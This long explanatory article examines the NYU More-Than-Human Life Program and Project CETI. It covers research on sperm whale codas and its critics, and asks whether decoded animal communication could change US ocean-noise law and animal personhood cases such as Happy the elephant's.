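# Could decoding animal communication change animal rights law? The work of NYU's More-Than-Human Life Program and Project CETI

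## The project, the whales and the legal terms

The More-Than-Human Life (MOTH) Program at New York University School of Law works on legal rights for animals, ecosystems and other parts of nature. Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, is a nonprofit organisation that records sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica and analyses their calls with artificial intelligence. Since 2024 the two have worked together on how the law ought to change if people came to understand what animals communicate to one another. Nobody yet understands what whales communicate. The lawyers are deliberately working ahead of the science, so the current state of the science is part of the legal question.

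César Rodríguez-Garavito, a law professor, founded and directs MOTH, earlier called the More-Than-Human Rights Project. David Gruber, a biologist, founded CETI. Rodríguez-Garavito recalls that they met at a conference in Los Angeles where each was presenting his own project. He describes their collaboration as an exercise in thinking "10, 20, 30 years out" in the same NYU Law interview, *AI-enabled decoding of whale communication could bolster animal rights, César Rodríguez-Garavito argues*. MOTH announced the partnership on 27 March 2024 in *Listening to the More-Than-Human World* (2024). The partners planned a pilot legal action that would use findings like CETI's to strengthen protection for animals, and a set of ethical rules for the research itself. Project CETI (2024) published its own announcement that August.

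In 2025 the partners published a long law review article, *What if We Understood What Animals Are Saying?*, by Rodríguez-Garavito, Gruber, the NYU lawyer Ashley Otilia Nemeth and the Berkeley linguist Gašper Beguš. Gruber is CETI's president and Beguš leads its linguistics work, so the article's account of the whale science partly describes their own work. A preprint was online by the end of April 2025, when *The MOTH Program & Project CETI explore how understanding whale communication can reshape the law*, from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, described the article as forthcoming. NYU Law dates its publication in *Ecology Law Quarterly* to October 2025. According to the MOTH Program's *Nonhuman Animal Communication Technologies*, the ethical rules followed in November 2025 as twelve principles called the PEPP Framework, with an accompanying report.

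### How CETI records whales

Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues describe three kinds of equipment. Fixed arrays of hydrophones (underwater microphones) together map whale calls in three dimensions over twenty square kilometres. Aerial drones deliver small tags that attach temporarily to the whales with suction cups. Each tag has three microphones, a heart-rate sensor, motion sensors, and depth and temperature gauges. Robotic gliders 2.7 metres long pick up sound at depths of up to a thousand metres and follow individual whales by their voices. Biologists also record what the animals are doing. These data give context to the recordings, which show the order of the sounds, but decoding them also requires knowing which whale called, which whales were nearby and what happened next.

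Much of the published work still relies on older material, though. CETI builds on the Dominica Sperm Whale Project, a long-running field study, and CETI's best-known paper uses recordings made from 2005 to 2018.

Sperm whales click by forcing air through a pair of "phonic lips" inside the nose. They use clicks to navigate and find prey in the dark. They also exchange short patterns of clicks, called codas, when they socialise or between foraging dives. A coda usually lasts less than two seconds, and biologists have traditionally sorted codas by the number of clicks and the gaps between them. A common type off Dominica is 1+1+3, which is two widely spaced clicks, then three in quick succession. Researchers have counted about 150 types worldwide and 21 in the Caribbean.

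### What researchers have found in codas

The best-established finding is that sperm whale clans have their own dialects of codas, which Luke Rendell and Hal Whitehead described in 2003. Each clan is made up of family units, in which females live with their young. Later research, which Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues cite, found that dialects grow more distinct in waters where clans often meet, as one would expect if whales use codas to mark who belongs. Dialects may also still be forming. Simms (2026), in *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world' appear to be evolving 2 different dialects*, reported that the Mediterranean population might be splitting into two groups that call differently. Linguists would say that these dialects carry social meaning. So does an accent, which can reveal a speaker's background to a listener who doesn't understand the words. But a coda type may be a poor way to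 identify a single whale. According to *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026), the 1+1+3 coda does not reliably distinguish individuals within a family unit.

A second finding is that codas have parts. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, took 8,719 codas from one Caribbean clan, the calls of at least sixty whales, and asked whether the 21 known types were really 21 separate signals. They found that four features account for the variety:

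- Rhythm is the relative spacing of the clicks, and comes in 18 kinds.
- Tempo is the coda's overall length, which clusters around a few values.
- Rubato, a term borrowed from music, is a slight stretching or shrinking of that length from one coda to the next.
- Ornamentation is an extra click at the end, present in about 4 per cent of codas.

The whales seem to attend to at least some of these features. When two whales called over each other, their codas differed in length by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that did not overlap. An ornamented coda from the leading whale also made the other more likely to join in, pause or fall silent. Because the features combine, the number of distinguishable codas rises nearly tenfold. Sharma and colleagues call the result a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet". The term somewhat overstates their findings, since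 letters spell words and the researchers leave open what many codas are for.

The third and most contested finding is about the sound of the clicks rather than their timing. Beguš trained a neural network to imitate codas and found that frequency was one of the properties it relied on. He then cut the silences out of real recordings, so that the clicks ran together like the pulses of a human voice, and studied them with the tools phoneticians use for vowels. Human vowels differ in their formants, the frequencies at which the throat and mouth resonate. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,214 codas from whales wearing tags and found two patterns. An "a-coda" has one formant below 10 kilohertz, at about 5.8, and an "i-coda" has two, at about 3.8 and 6.6. The same 1+1+3 rhythm can come in either form. The clicks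 within a coda usually match, and the researchers argue that a-like and i-like clicks would mix if the difference were random or had an outside cause. They hypothesise that an air sac in the whale's nose shapes the sound as the mouth does in speech. They left out three whales that had few codas and no i-codas, so the sample cannot show whether every whale makes both.

*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, April 2026) reports five ways in which the two forms behave like vowels in human languages. For example, about half of 1+1+3 codas are i-codas, but i-codas are much rarer in several other coda types. A-codas also generally last longer than i-codas. When a whale switches from one form to the other, the first click of the new coda sometimes still matches the old one, much as neighbouring sounds blur together in speech. The length differences are based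 on few whales. The durations in the group's poster, *The phonology of sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) coda vowels*, come from four whales, and the split of i-codas into short and long appears in at least three of them.

These results complicate a figure in the law review article. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues estimate that the whales' repertoire has between one hundred and five hundred distinct units, and add that vowels and diphthongs (codas whose formants rise or fall) could multiply it by four or more. Multiplying is valid only if every vowel is equally available with every rhythm. The 2026 paper shows that this is not the case, so the calls can carry less information than the multiplied figure suggests. Even a large repertoire would show only that the whales have the capacity to send many different messages.

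### Whether this resembles language

Nobody has shown that any coda refers to anything. Reference is the link between a signal and what it stands for, which makes "pit" and "pat" different words. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues write that "the same has not yet been established in sperm whale codas", and the 2025 vowel paper likewise allows that the patterns may have no meaningful function at all. Rodríguez-Garavito and Beguš are less careful in interviews. Rodríguez-Garavito spoke to NYU Law of the whales' "complex languages". Beguš told Spowart, a University of California writer, that whales make the vowel sounds "intentionally", whereas Beguš and colleagues had written "probably actively controlled".

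Rendell, who helped to discover the clans, is also the sharpest critic of the vowel comparison. In November 2025 he called it "completely nonsense" in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. One of his objections is that a sperm whale click consists of several pulses in quick succession, which can create ripples in a recording that look very like the pattern CETI found. The worry is reasonable. *Music of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026) lists the whale's orientation and the equipment among the things that alter a click's measured spectrum. Beguš replied that codas from other laboratories, with different equipment, show the same pattern, though that work was then unpublished. The published paper also partly answers the objection. For one check, the team measured only a 3.5-millisecond slice around the first pulse of each click, which ought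 to keep the later pulses out. The tags also ride on the calling whale, so the angle between whale and microphone should hardly change from one coda to the next, yet the form can switch. The recording objection looks weaker than it did in 2025, though it hasn't been ruled out.

Rendell also objects that there is no evidence that whales respond to the difference, and his critics have a weaker answer to this. Stephanie King, a marine biologist at Bristol, doubts that the whales notice the pattern or produce it on purpose. She thinks it more likely reflects arousal, or how alert or relaxed the animal is. Shane Gero of CETI accepts that it might encode emotional state. The 2026 results do not rule out this explanation. It is hard to see why a faulty recording would favour one rhythm over another, but an excited whale might well choose different rhythms and also sound different.

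A July 2026 study has the same difficulty. CETI's team compared nearly 1,400 codas from 15 whales and found that codas were shorter and a-codas more frequent near ships, according to National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026). Beguš said this was perhaps "the first glimpse of meaning". Gruber said it was unknown whether the whales were "talking about the boats" or reacting to the noise. Some i-codas may also have been mistaken for a-codas. The two forms were harder to tell apart in noise, and an i-coda with one of its two formants masked would look like an a-coda.

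Some critics object to the vocabulary. Denise Herzing, who has studied dolphins for over forty years, told Science News that the word "vowel" will lead readers to imagine something like human language, and that unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s halted communication research in her field for a long time. She still thinks the pattern is well worth exploring. Rendell had earlier expressed concern in The New York Times (2024) that AI models treat whale calls as a kind of language when they might be more like music. Sinha and Chavan have since sorted codas, Bach violin performances, drum grooves and sung melodies into acoustic groups and measured the patterns in each sequence. A coda was followed by another from the same group 44 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for bars of drumming, 41 per cent for Bach and 19 per cent for the melodies. All four kinds of sequence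 had measurable regularity. Such regularity is therefore poor evidence that codas refer to anything, since Bach's violin music has plenty of it and refers to nothing.

Other outside researchers are more positive. In *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'* (Kemeny, 2026), Maël Leroux, who studies primates at Rennes, said the blurring of neighbouring sounds was among the most striking results. In Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, Mason Youngblood of Stony Brook University considered it undeniable that the sounds can convey more information than people had thought. Both remarks are compatible with Rendell's second objection, because they concern what information the system could carry.

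### Capacity and content

The law review article rests on two separate hypotheses, one about capacity (scientists have proved that whales have language) and one about content (people know what the signals mean). Either could be true without the other. Scholars are confident that Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, records a language, but they cannot read it. Conversely, people know roughly what the alarm calls of vervet monkeys mean, though few would say that vervets have language. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth and colleagues played recorded alarm calls to wild vervets with no predator nearby, and the monkeys reacted differently to the calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. No comparable experiment has shown that whales treat the two forms of their vowels differently.

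The evidence needed to show that cetaceans have a capacity for language depends on how language is defined. Some linguists hold that it requires mechanisms found only in humans, while others see it as a matter of degree. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues lean towards the second view. They note that other species use symbols and combine signals, and that few features of language still seem uniquely human, chiefly recursion (putting a phrase inside a phrase of the same kind) and the ability to reason about language itself. They think proof for cetaceans is "within reach". They also argue that codas could carry complex reference because sperm whales do not call mainly to find mates. This inference is weak, because codas might keep a family together or express excitement without referring to anything. The team adds, correctly, that failing to find language would not show its absence, since humans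 might be unable to perceive it. But this also means that no unsuccessful search could count against the hypothesis, and a judge would want evidence in its favour.

Researchers still know little about what the whales' calls mean. Gruber told Kemeny that CETI can begin to predict simple behaviour, such as diving, from the whales' voices, but a call that predicts a dive does not necessarily mean "dive". Taylor Hersh, who studies sperm whale clans, told Michigan Public (2024) that parts of whale communication may differ from ours in ways people will probably never fully grasp.

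The legal arguments follow the same distinction between capacity and content. Evidence of capacity would make whales look more like humans. The authors hope it might help whales as research on intelligence helped great apes, but concede that it might not be enough. The more ambitious proposals depend on content, which would be evidence about the whales' own lives, such as what disturbs them and how much they suffer. As of late 2026, scientists have established neither capacity nor content.

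### The legal terms

Five terms recur in these proposals, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

*Property* is what the law lets someone own. An aquarium owns its dolphins. A wild whale has no owner, but the law still classes it as something people can own rather than as someone who can own property.

A *legal right* is a claim that the law recognises and that others have a duty to respect. In 2023 Ojai, California, became the first US city to recognise such a right for an animal when its city council gave elephants a right to bodily liberty.

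*Standing* is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Someone who regularly watches whales in a bay may have standing to challenge a permit for activity that would drive the whales away, because she would personally lose the chance to watch them.

A *legal person* is a being or entity that the law treats as able to hold rights. A company, for example, can own property and sue in its own name, and its legal personhood doesn't depend on an ability to talk.

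*Rights of nature* are rights that belong to ecosystems, species or nature as a whole. In 2008, Ecuador became the first country to write them into its constitution.

An animal can have legal protection, a right or legal personhood without having the others. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 forbids people to "take" a whale, which covers killing, capturing and harassing it. The Act protects the whale but gives it no right that it can assert in court. The government enforces the ban, and people with standing of their own sometimes do too. Ojai's elephants have a right on paper, but Rodríguez-Garavito told NYU Law that no US case has yet recognised an animal as a legal person. Better knowledge of whale calls could therefore tighten enforcement of the 1972 Act without changing the whale's legal status.

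## Whether knowledge changes the law, and the case of ocean noise

The proposals from MOTH and CETI rest on a historical argument by Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues that discoveries about animals have repeatedly changed the law. Their first example is the humpback whale. Katy Payne and Roger Payne, a biologist who studied sound and later advised CETI, heard humpbacks in Bermuda on tapes that Frank Watlington, a US Navy engineer, had recorded. Watlington gave them hundreds of hours of tape and asked them to save the whales. In 1970 the Paynes released an album, *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, which became the soundtrack of the Save the Whales movement. Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) two years later. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, which is still in force.

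These events certainly happened in this order, but the authors claim only that the movement "contributed" to the new laws, and even that is hard to check. Their source for the movement's success is an essay that Payne himself wrote for Time in 2023, and they quote no legislator who mentioned the songs. Congress had reason to act whether or not anyone bought the record, because whalers had been destroying whale populations for decades, at a pace a writer had already called "appalling" in 1940. The MMPA also protects seals and sea lions, for which there was no such album.

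The songs probably did help change the law, although nobody knew what they meant or had proved that they were language. Payne and his colleague Scott McVay had shown that humpbacks repeat long patterns of sound with considerable precision, which is a finding about structure.

There is better evidence that knowledge influenced the law on great apes, because officials cited the science. New Zealand banned research on them in 1999, except where it benefits the animal or its species, after a submission from the Great Ape Project, a campaign founded by the philosophers Peter Singer and Paola Cavalieri. The EU's 2010 directive on animal experiments, which allows the use of great apes only in rare cases, describes them as the species closest to humans, with the most advanced social skills. When the US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting chimpanzee research in 2015, its director, Francis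 Collins, called chimpanzees "our closest relatives". That decision almost ended such research worldwide, since the institutes also fund work abroad.

These examples apply only partly to whales. Much of the argument for apes was that they are closely related to humans, which sperm whales are not, whatever we learn about their codas. The bans also applied to laboratories, whereas reducing ocean noise would require changes from the shipping industry. A closer precedent is Canada's 2019 ban on keeping whales and dolphins in captivity for commercial purposes. Its supporters pointed to the animals' intelligence and social lives, and did not need to know what the animals were communicating.

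### Harm that people already know about

Campaigners in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt relied on much the same science. In 2016 the organisation Sentience Politics proposed a constitutional right to life and to bodily and mental integrity for all nonhuman primates, citing their genetic closeness to humans and their mental abilities in its policy paper. The cantonal parliament declared the initiative invalid in 2018, but the Federal Supreme Court later held that cantons may give animals fundamental rights. Voters rejected the proposal in February 2022. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues reasonably take the episode as a sign that science can open legal paths. It also shows that voters can refuse rights to an animal even after hearing strong evidence about its mind, and scientists know far more about primates' minds than about the meaning of whale calls.

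The authors raise a harder objection to their own argument, which is that people already know they hurt whales and dolphins and mostly carry on. Ships kill about 20,000 whales a year, according to a figure the authors take from the campaign group Friend of the Sea. Bycatch, or accidental capture in fishing gear, kills at least 300,000 cetaceans a year, according to the International Whaling Commission. The authors concede that "knowledge of general suffering has proven insufficient" and that decoding might be too. They reply that people know the harm occurs without appreciating how the animals experience it, and that decoded calls could convey that experience.

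That reply is speculative, and it is weakest where the most animals die. Nobody doubts that a net harms the dolphin that drowns in it, so a regulator would learn little from a translation. But a whale exposed to noise near a shipping lane usually survives, and people can reasonably disagree about how much the noise harms it. If decoded calls can change a legal outcome under existing law, they will probably do so in a dispute of this kind.

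There is already a good deal of evidence about ocean noise. The paper cites research showing that low-frequency noise along major shipping routes rose thirty-two-fold in fifty years. Christopher Clark, a marine scientist, estimates that routine traffic deprives right whales in Cape Cod Bay of 50 to 70 per cent of their opportunities to communicate. When ship traffic in the Bay of Fundy fell after 11 September 2001, underwater noise dropped by six decibels and stress hormone levels in right whales' droppings also fell.

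### What counts as taking a whale

Harassment, one of the forms of "take" that the MMPA forbids, has two levels. Level A harassment is an act of pursuit, torment or annoyance that could injure the animal. Level B harassment is one that could disturb it by disrupting behaviour such as migration, nursing, breeding or feeding. For continuous noise, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal agency responsible for whales, sets the Level B threshold at 120 decibels, as received by the animal. A large tanker at twenty miles an hour can produce about 190 decibels at the source, but the sound fades with distance, so it exceeds the threshold only for animals within a certain range of the ship.

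A company may legally harass whales if it gets permission first. NMFS can allow it to take small numbers of animals if the effect on the species or stock is negligible and the company keeps the disturbance as low as practicable.

The process starts with an application, and no shipping company appears to have filed one. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues found no MMPA application for shipping noise in agency records going back to 2013, and an NMFS official confirmed that none had arrived since at least 2010. Companies have little reason to apply, because each judges for itself whether its ships are likely to take whales, and NMFS cannot make it apply. The 120-decibel guidance matters only after a company applies, and by applying it would in effect admit that its ships disturb whales. A permit must also cover a "specified activity" in a specified region, which suits a drilling project better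 than the combined noise of thousands of ships.

The Endangered Species Act (ESA) has similar rules for species the government has listed, including sperm whales. Section 9 forbids people to take a listed endangered animal, and "take" includes "harass" and "harm". Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that projects they carry out or authorise are unlikely to jeopardise a listed species or destroy its critical habitat.

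To define "harass", the authors quote a US Fish and Wildlife Service regulation, but the agency responsible for whales is NMFS, which has no regulatory definition of its own. NMFS relies on guidance from 2016, which Carrubba (2023) adapted and renewed in *Guidance on the Endangered Species Act Term "Harass"*. The guidance is worded much like the regulation, so the authors' argument still holds. But its test is more demanding than the MMPA's test for Level B harassment, which requires only a potential disruption of behaviour. Under the ESA guidance, the disruption must be significant enough to raise the risk of injury, which includes damage to an animal's growth, health, reproduction or chances of survival. Carrubba notes that the same activity may therefore count as harassment under one Act but not the other.

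Since the paper was written, the two agencies have rescinded their definition of "harm", which included damage to habitat that kills or injures animals by seriously impairing behaviour such as feeding or migrating. They proposed the change in April 2025, received about 358,000 comments, and deleted the definition without replacing it on 14 July 2026, with effect from 14 September, according to the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026). Opponents filed three lawsuits within days, according to the National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026).

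The agencies' reasoning may matter more to whales than the deletion itself. They adopted the view in Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in a 1995 Supreme Court case that a take must be an act "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal". They apply this to every verb in the definition of "take", including "harass". Nobody directs engine noise at a particular whale, so on this reading shipping noise would almost never be a take under the ESA, however clearly whales' calls showed distress. The agencies formally removed only the definition of "harm", so the guidance on harassment does not automatically lapse, but it is hard to reconcile with the new position. Section 7 still applies in full, as does the MMPA, which has its own statutory definition of harassment.

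### The belugas of Cook Inlet

Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues found only one case that used these Acts to challenge a permit over continuous vessel noise, *Cook Inletkeeper v. Raimondo*. It concerned the beluga whales of Cook Inlet in Alaska, whose numbers had fallen from about 1,300 in 1979 to 279 in 2018. Hilcorp, an oil and gas company, planned to drill there with a mobile rig towed by up to three tugs. It estimated that, without mitigation, the tugs would harass 15 belugas on the way to one group of wells and four more elsewhere. In 2019 NMFS allowed Hilcorp to harass up to 35 belugas a year for five years, a figure that included no harassment by the tugs. Hilcorp later wrote that, on the agency's recommendation, it had stopped evaluating the tugs' noise.

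NMFS accepted that a towing tug's noise could exceed 120 decibels up to 2,154 metres away, but thought take unlikely because tugs move predictably, few marine mammals live in the area, and those that do were "likely habituated to the existing baseline of commercial ship traffic". In the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), Judge Gleason found this conclusion arbitrary and capricious, the legal term for an agency decision that lacks a reasoned basis.

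She wrote that a low density of whales might justify a low estimate but not an estimate of zero. NMFS had acknowledged 143 summer sightings of belugas near some of the possible well sites, and the tugs' route crossed the whales' critical habitat. The agency's recovery plan ranked tugs as the most important source of human noise that might hinder the belugas' recovery. The safety zone around the tugs extended only 1,500 metres, and the crews could not safely shut down while towing.

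The government's lawyers also argued that any disturbance would be brief. Gleason answered that noise causes a take if it makes a beluga leave its feeding place, even if the whale soon comes back. Whether the effect on the population is negligible is a separate question.

Gleason found only that NMFS had given no adequate grounds for assuming that ships no longer troubled the belugas, not that ships still troubled them. She rejected the plaintiffs' complaints about the safety measures for seismic surveys. In her *Order on Remedy* (2021), she cancelled the permission for tugs towing rigs, except for one platform's drilling that year, and left Hilcorp's other permissions in place while NMFS reconsidered.

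The lawsuit forced NMFS to account for the noise of Hilcorp's tugs, but Hilcorp could still get permission to make it. NMFS (2024) assessed a permit for harassment by the tugs, and a later assessment by NMFS (2026) still measured their noise against the 120-decibel threshold. In its biological opinion, *Hilcorp Cook Inlet Tugs Towing a Jack-up Rig* (2024), the agency concluded that the work would not jeopardise the belugas.

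### What decoded calls could add

The plaintiffs won without any evidence of what belugas communicate. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues argue that such evidence could have directly tested the claim that belugas had habituated to the noise. A beluga that stays put while a tug passes may not mind the noise, or it may be unwilling to leave good feeding or unable to hear its companions, and an observer on deck cannot easily tell which. If researchers could show that belugas gave distress calls as tugs approached, or kept repeating calls that got no answer, NMFS would struggle to maintain that the animals were used to the traffic.

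Such evidence can affect NMFS's decisions under the ESA. The agency must use the best scientific data available when it assesses a project, and new information about the project's effects can oblige it to reopen the assessment. Decoded calls might also help plaintiffs who want a court to halt shipping in a particular area, since they have to prove irreparable harm. The legal scholar Benjamin Harris found that researchers had linked ship traffic to stress in right whales but had not comprehensively documented how that stress affects their behaviour and bodies. Decoded calls could fill some of this gap by showing that a whale is disturbed, but researchers would still have to follow whales over time to learn whether disturbed animals have fewer calves.

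Applying the MMPA may not require translating whale calls. CETI's finding that sperm whales use shorter codas near ships is evidence of changed behaviour whatever the codas mean, and the Act's test is only whether noise could disrupt behaviour. Knowing what the calls mean would matter more for showing how serious the disruption was.

Decoding might also help the other side. If decoded calls suggested that whales took little notice of ships, an oil company's lawyers would cite them. Translating sperm whale codas also would not establish what belugas were communicating, or whether they were used to tugs.

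### Limits that evidence cannot remove

For ordinary shipping, missing evidence is not the main obstacle. The noise close to a large tanker is already far above 120 decibels. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues hope that decoded calls would lead NMFS to adopt more protective thresholds, which might put the industry on notice. But a lower threshold would have no direct effect on a company that never applies for a permit.

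The MMPA has no citizen-suit provision, so conservation groups cannot use it to sue a shipping line for taking whales and can only challenge government actions. They could go to court over the tugs in Cook Inlet because Hilcorp had applied for a permit and NMFS had issued one. When a shipping line doesn't apply, there is no permit to challenge, and NMFS cannot order it to apply. The government could in principle enforce the ban on unauthorised take itself. Better evidence might encourage it to do so but would not oblige it to.

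The ESA does allow citizens to sue, but a federal appeals court indicated in 1995 that nobody is required to apply for a permit under that Act, so the authors doubt that a judge would order a shipping line to apply. A group could instead ask for an injunction against the traffic itself, but it would have to persuade the judge that undirected noise can be a take, which the agencies now deny. Their reading does not bind the courts, because judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. The authors warn that judges might decide that the Acts do not require the government to regulate vessel noise at all.

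Only Congress could add a citizen-suit provision to the MMPA or require shipping lines to apply for permits. The humpback album is a better guide to how that might happen than the Cook Inlet case, because legislators can act on public feeling without the proof that a court requires. If recordings of sperm whales moved people as the humpback recordings did, Congress might change the law before anyone had translated the whales' codas.

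## New rights, standing and legal personhood

Stricter enforcement of the existing Acts would not give whales legal claims of their own. Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues therefore also consider legal personhood and, for individual whales, rights modelled on human rights.

They point out that American law already treats some animals a little like people. In a few states, divorce courts decide custody of a pet by a standard similar to the one for children, and by the end of 2022 judges in 38 states could include pets in domestic violence protection orders. Legislators passed these laws without knowing what a dog's barks mean. But the laws are for animals that people live with, and the authors concede that even pets have not gained recognised rights this way.

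### Freedom from torture and cruel treatment

In international law, torture generally means severe physical or mental suffering that officials inflict, approve or tolerate for a purpose such as punishment or extracting information. "Other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" covers lesser suffering and does not require such a purpose. The authors suggest that whales might gain a right to be free from both.

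Their argument starts from the fact that human rights bodies condemn some treatment that leaves no physical injury. In 1997 the UN Committee against Torture found that Israel's use of hooding, loud music, sleep deprivation and cold air amounted to torture. Human rights bodies also recognise the suffering of victims' relatives. In a 1983 case against Uruguay, one body held that a mother was herself a victim because of her anguish over her daughter's disappearance.

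The authors argue that whales suffer comparable harms. Noise can deafen a whale or drown out its companions' calls. A North Atlantic right whale called Juno swam for at least a month beside a calf that had deep propeller wounds and eventually died of them. Hunters in the Faroe Islands drive pods into shallow water and kill the animals in front of one another. The authors compare the capture of calves for aquariums to enforced disappearance.

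Finally, they argue that decoded calls could show how severe this suffering is. Observers could see the wounds on Juno's calf but couldn't see what Juno experienced. Researchers have observed a dolphin handling the body of her calf while making signature whistles, which identify individuals much as names do. She may have been grieving, or calling to the calf and expecting an answer. Knowing what the whistles meant might show which.

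The paper does not claim that anyone is breaking the existing treaties, which do not cover animals. It notes that even if they did, requirements such as purpose and state of mind would be obstacles. For example, a captain does not run an engine to punish a whale. Decoding cannot remove this obstacle, because a whale's calls are evidence of what the whale feels, not of why people acted. A right against cruel treatment would therefore suit ocean noise better than a right against torture, though a legislature would still have to create it.

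The main precedent that Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues cite also supports the weaker right, although they misdescribe it. In 1971 the security forces in Northern Ireland interrogated fourteen men using five techniques: forced standing against a wall, hooding, continuous loud hissing noise, and deprivation of sleep and of food and drink. The researchers write that the European Commission of Human Rights treated such methods as torture and that the European Court of Human Rights confirmed this. The Commission did find torture, unanimously, in 1976. In 1978 the Court found inhuman and degrading treatment by sixteen votes to one, but held by thirteen to four that the techniques were not torture, because they did not cause suffering of the "particular intensity and cruelty" that the word implies.

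Both decisions appear in the European Court of Human Rights' *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (2018), the judgment the authors cite. The Court refused Ireland's request to revise the 1978 finding, by six votes to one according to JURIST's *Europe rights court rejects Ireland’s request to revise torture judgment* (2018). Amnesty International stressed that this refusal did not settle whether the techniques would be torture under today's legal definition.

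Neither the Commission nor the Court ruled on noise alone. The Commission considered the five techniques in combination, as a way of breaking a prisoner's will, and said that too little sleep or food might not be prohibited by itself. The case is therefore not a close parallel to that of a whale exposed to shipping noise. But it helps the authors' argument in one respect, because the Court separated torture from lesser mistreatment mainly by the intensity of the suffering, which they hope decoded calls would reveal.

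### A right to cultural life

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives people a right to take part in cultural life, and the authors suggest something similar for whales. Biologists generally speak of culture when animals learn a behaviour from one another, keep it up and share it widely within a group. Sperm whale clans' dialects fit this description. A clan can have up to twenty thousand members, and researchers have found no genetic differences that explain why clans behave differently. Shane Gero of CETI argues that if the Caribbean whales died out, their knowledge of how to live around the islands would be lost, even if other sperm whales later moved in.

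The UN's guidance on the human right defines culture partly as the ways people "express their humanity", so this right would also need new law. The authors mention two possible results, better protection for cultural groups and "perhaps" an individual right. Protection for groups is much closer, since the Convention on Migratory Species, an international treaty, already provides for cultural data to inform the conservation of sperm whales in the eastern tropical Pacific. That did not require translating their codas. Decoding might still add a lot, for example by showing which whales pass on a clan's knowledge or what the clan loses when noise silences it.

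### Happy the elephant and legal duties

Happy, an elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for over four decades when the Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, asked New York's courts to move her to a sanctuary. It applied for habeas corpus, a procedure for freeing someone from unlawful detention. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused in June 2022 in *Nonhuman Rights v. Breheny* (2022). The vote was five to two, according to the University of Cincinnati Law Review's *The Sad Case of Happy the Elephant* (2022). In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court also refused habeas corpus to five zoo elephants.

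The New York majority held that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", and that Happy's intelligence, autonomy and emotions were not enough to extend it to her. It added that animals cannot bear legal duties. Letters Blogatory's *Elephant Habeas* quotes the judges as writing that animals can be held legally accountable "neither individually nor collectively".

The difficulty is that infants cannot be held accountable either. According to The New Yorker's *The Elephant in the Courtroom* (2022), the Nonhuman Rights Project had argued that perhaps a tenth of New York's people, including children and people in comas, have rights without responsibilities. The majority avoided this problem by comparing species, so that an infant qualifies as a member of a species that can bear duties. That protects infants but does not explain why an individual's status should depend on the abilities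 of other members of its species. The philosopher DeGrazia (2023) instead considers elephants' own characteristics and argues that they are at least "borderline persons", which would give them a solid basis for legal personhood.

In an earlier case, New York judges ruled that a chimpanzee's "cognitive and linguistic capabilities" did not amount to an ability to bear legal duties. Proof that whales have language would therefore probably not satisfy them, and Rodríguez-Garavito and colleagues look instead to the content of the calls, arguing that whales may already have duties to one another.

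Their best example is babysitting. Sperm whale calves cannot follow their mothers on deep dives, so other females look after them. Researchers followed two females, Fingers and Mysterio. Mysterio, who had no calf, was the main babysitter for Fingers's newborn, which later died. About a year afterwards Mysterio gave birth, and Fingers, now without a calf, became the main babysitter for Mysterio's until a third female had a calf and began to exchange care with Mysterio. The authors see in this a duty to provide care in return for a right to receive it. They also cite a birth that CETI filmed in July 2023, when eleven whales cooperated for hours to lift the newborn out of the water.

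Fingers may well have been returning a favour, but she may simply have been available, since each female babysat when she had no calf of her own. She may also have been fond of the other whale. The authors acknowledge that they assume the whales act by choice, and that calling such behaviour a responsibility risks reading human ideas into it.

A translation would be evidence of a duty only if it separated what a whale wants to do from what she thinks she owes. Calls that only arranged who stayed with the calf would not be enough, since ants also divide up work. The strongest evidence would come from a whale who failed to help. If the others then directed a particular call at her, if they used this call only for whales who had themselves received help, and if she usually responded by taking her turn, the pattern would be hard to explain without something like an idea of obligation, but nothing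 known about codas comes close to showing it.

Even this would show only that whales have duties to other whales. The New York judges asked whether an animal could fulfil "obligations imposed by law", and a whale that returns another whale's help with calf care still cannot obey a statute. The authors acknowledge that equivalent evidence about elephants might not have changed the ruling. The court could have found the evidence insufficient, or relied solely on the fact that Happy is not human. Habeas corpus, which challenges unlawful detention, would in any case do little for whales in the wild.

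### Cecilia the chimpanzee

In 2016, by contrast, Judge María Alejandra Mauricio of Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a thirty-year-old chimpanzee at the city's zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor records that Cecilia moved to a sanctuary in Brazil the next year.

Mauricio relied on scientific evidence about chimpanzees' minds, social lives and closeness to humans. She concluded that animals are legal persons because they have emotions and "metacognitive abilities", meaning they can in some sense think about their own thinking. The rights she described included living in an environment proper to the species, but she did not give Cecilia the same rights as a human.

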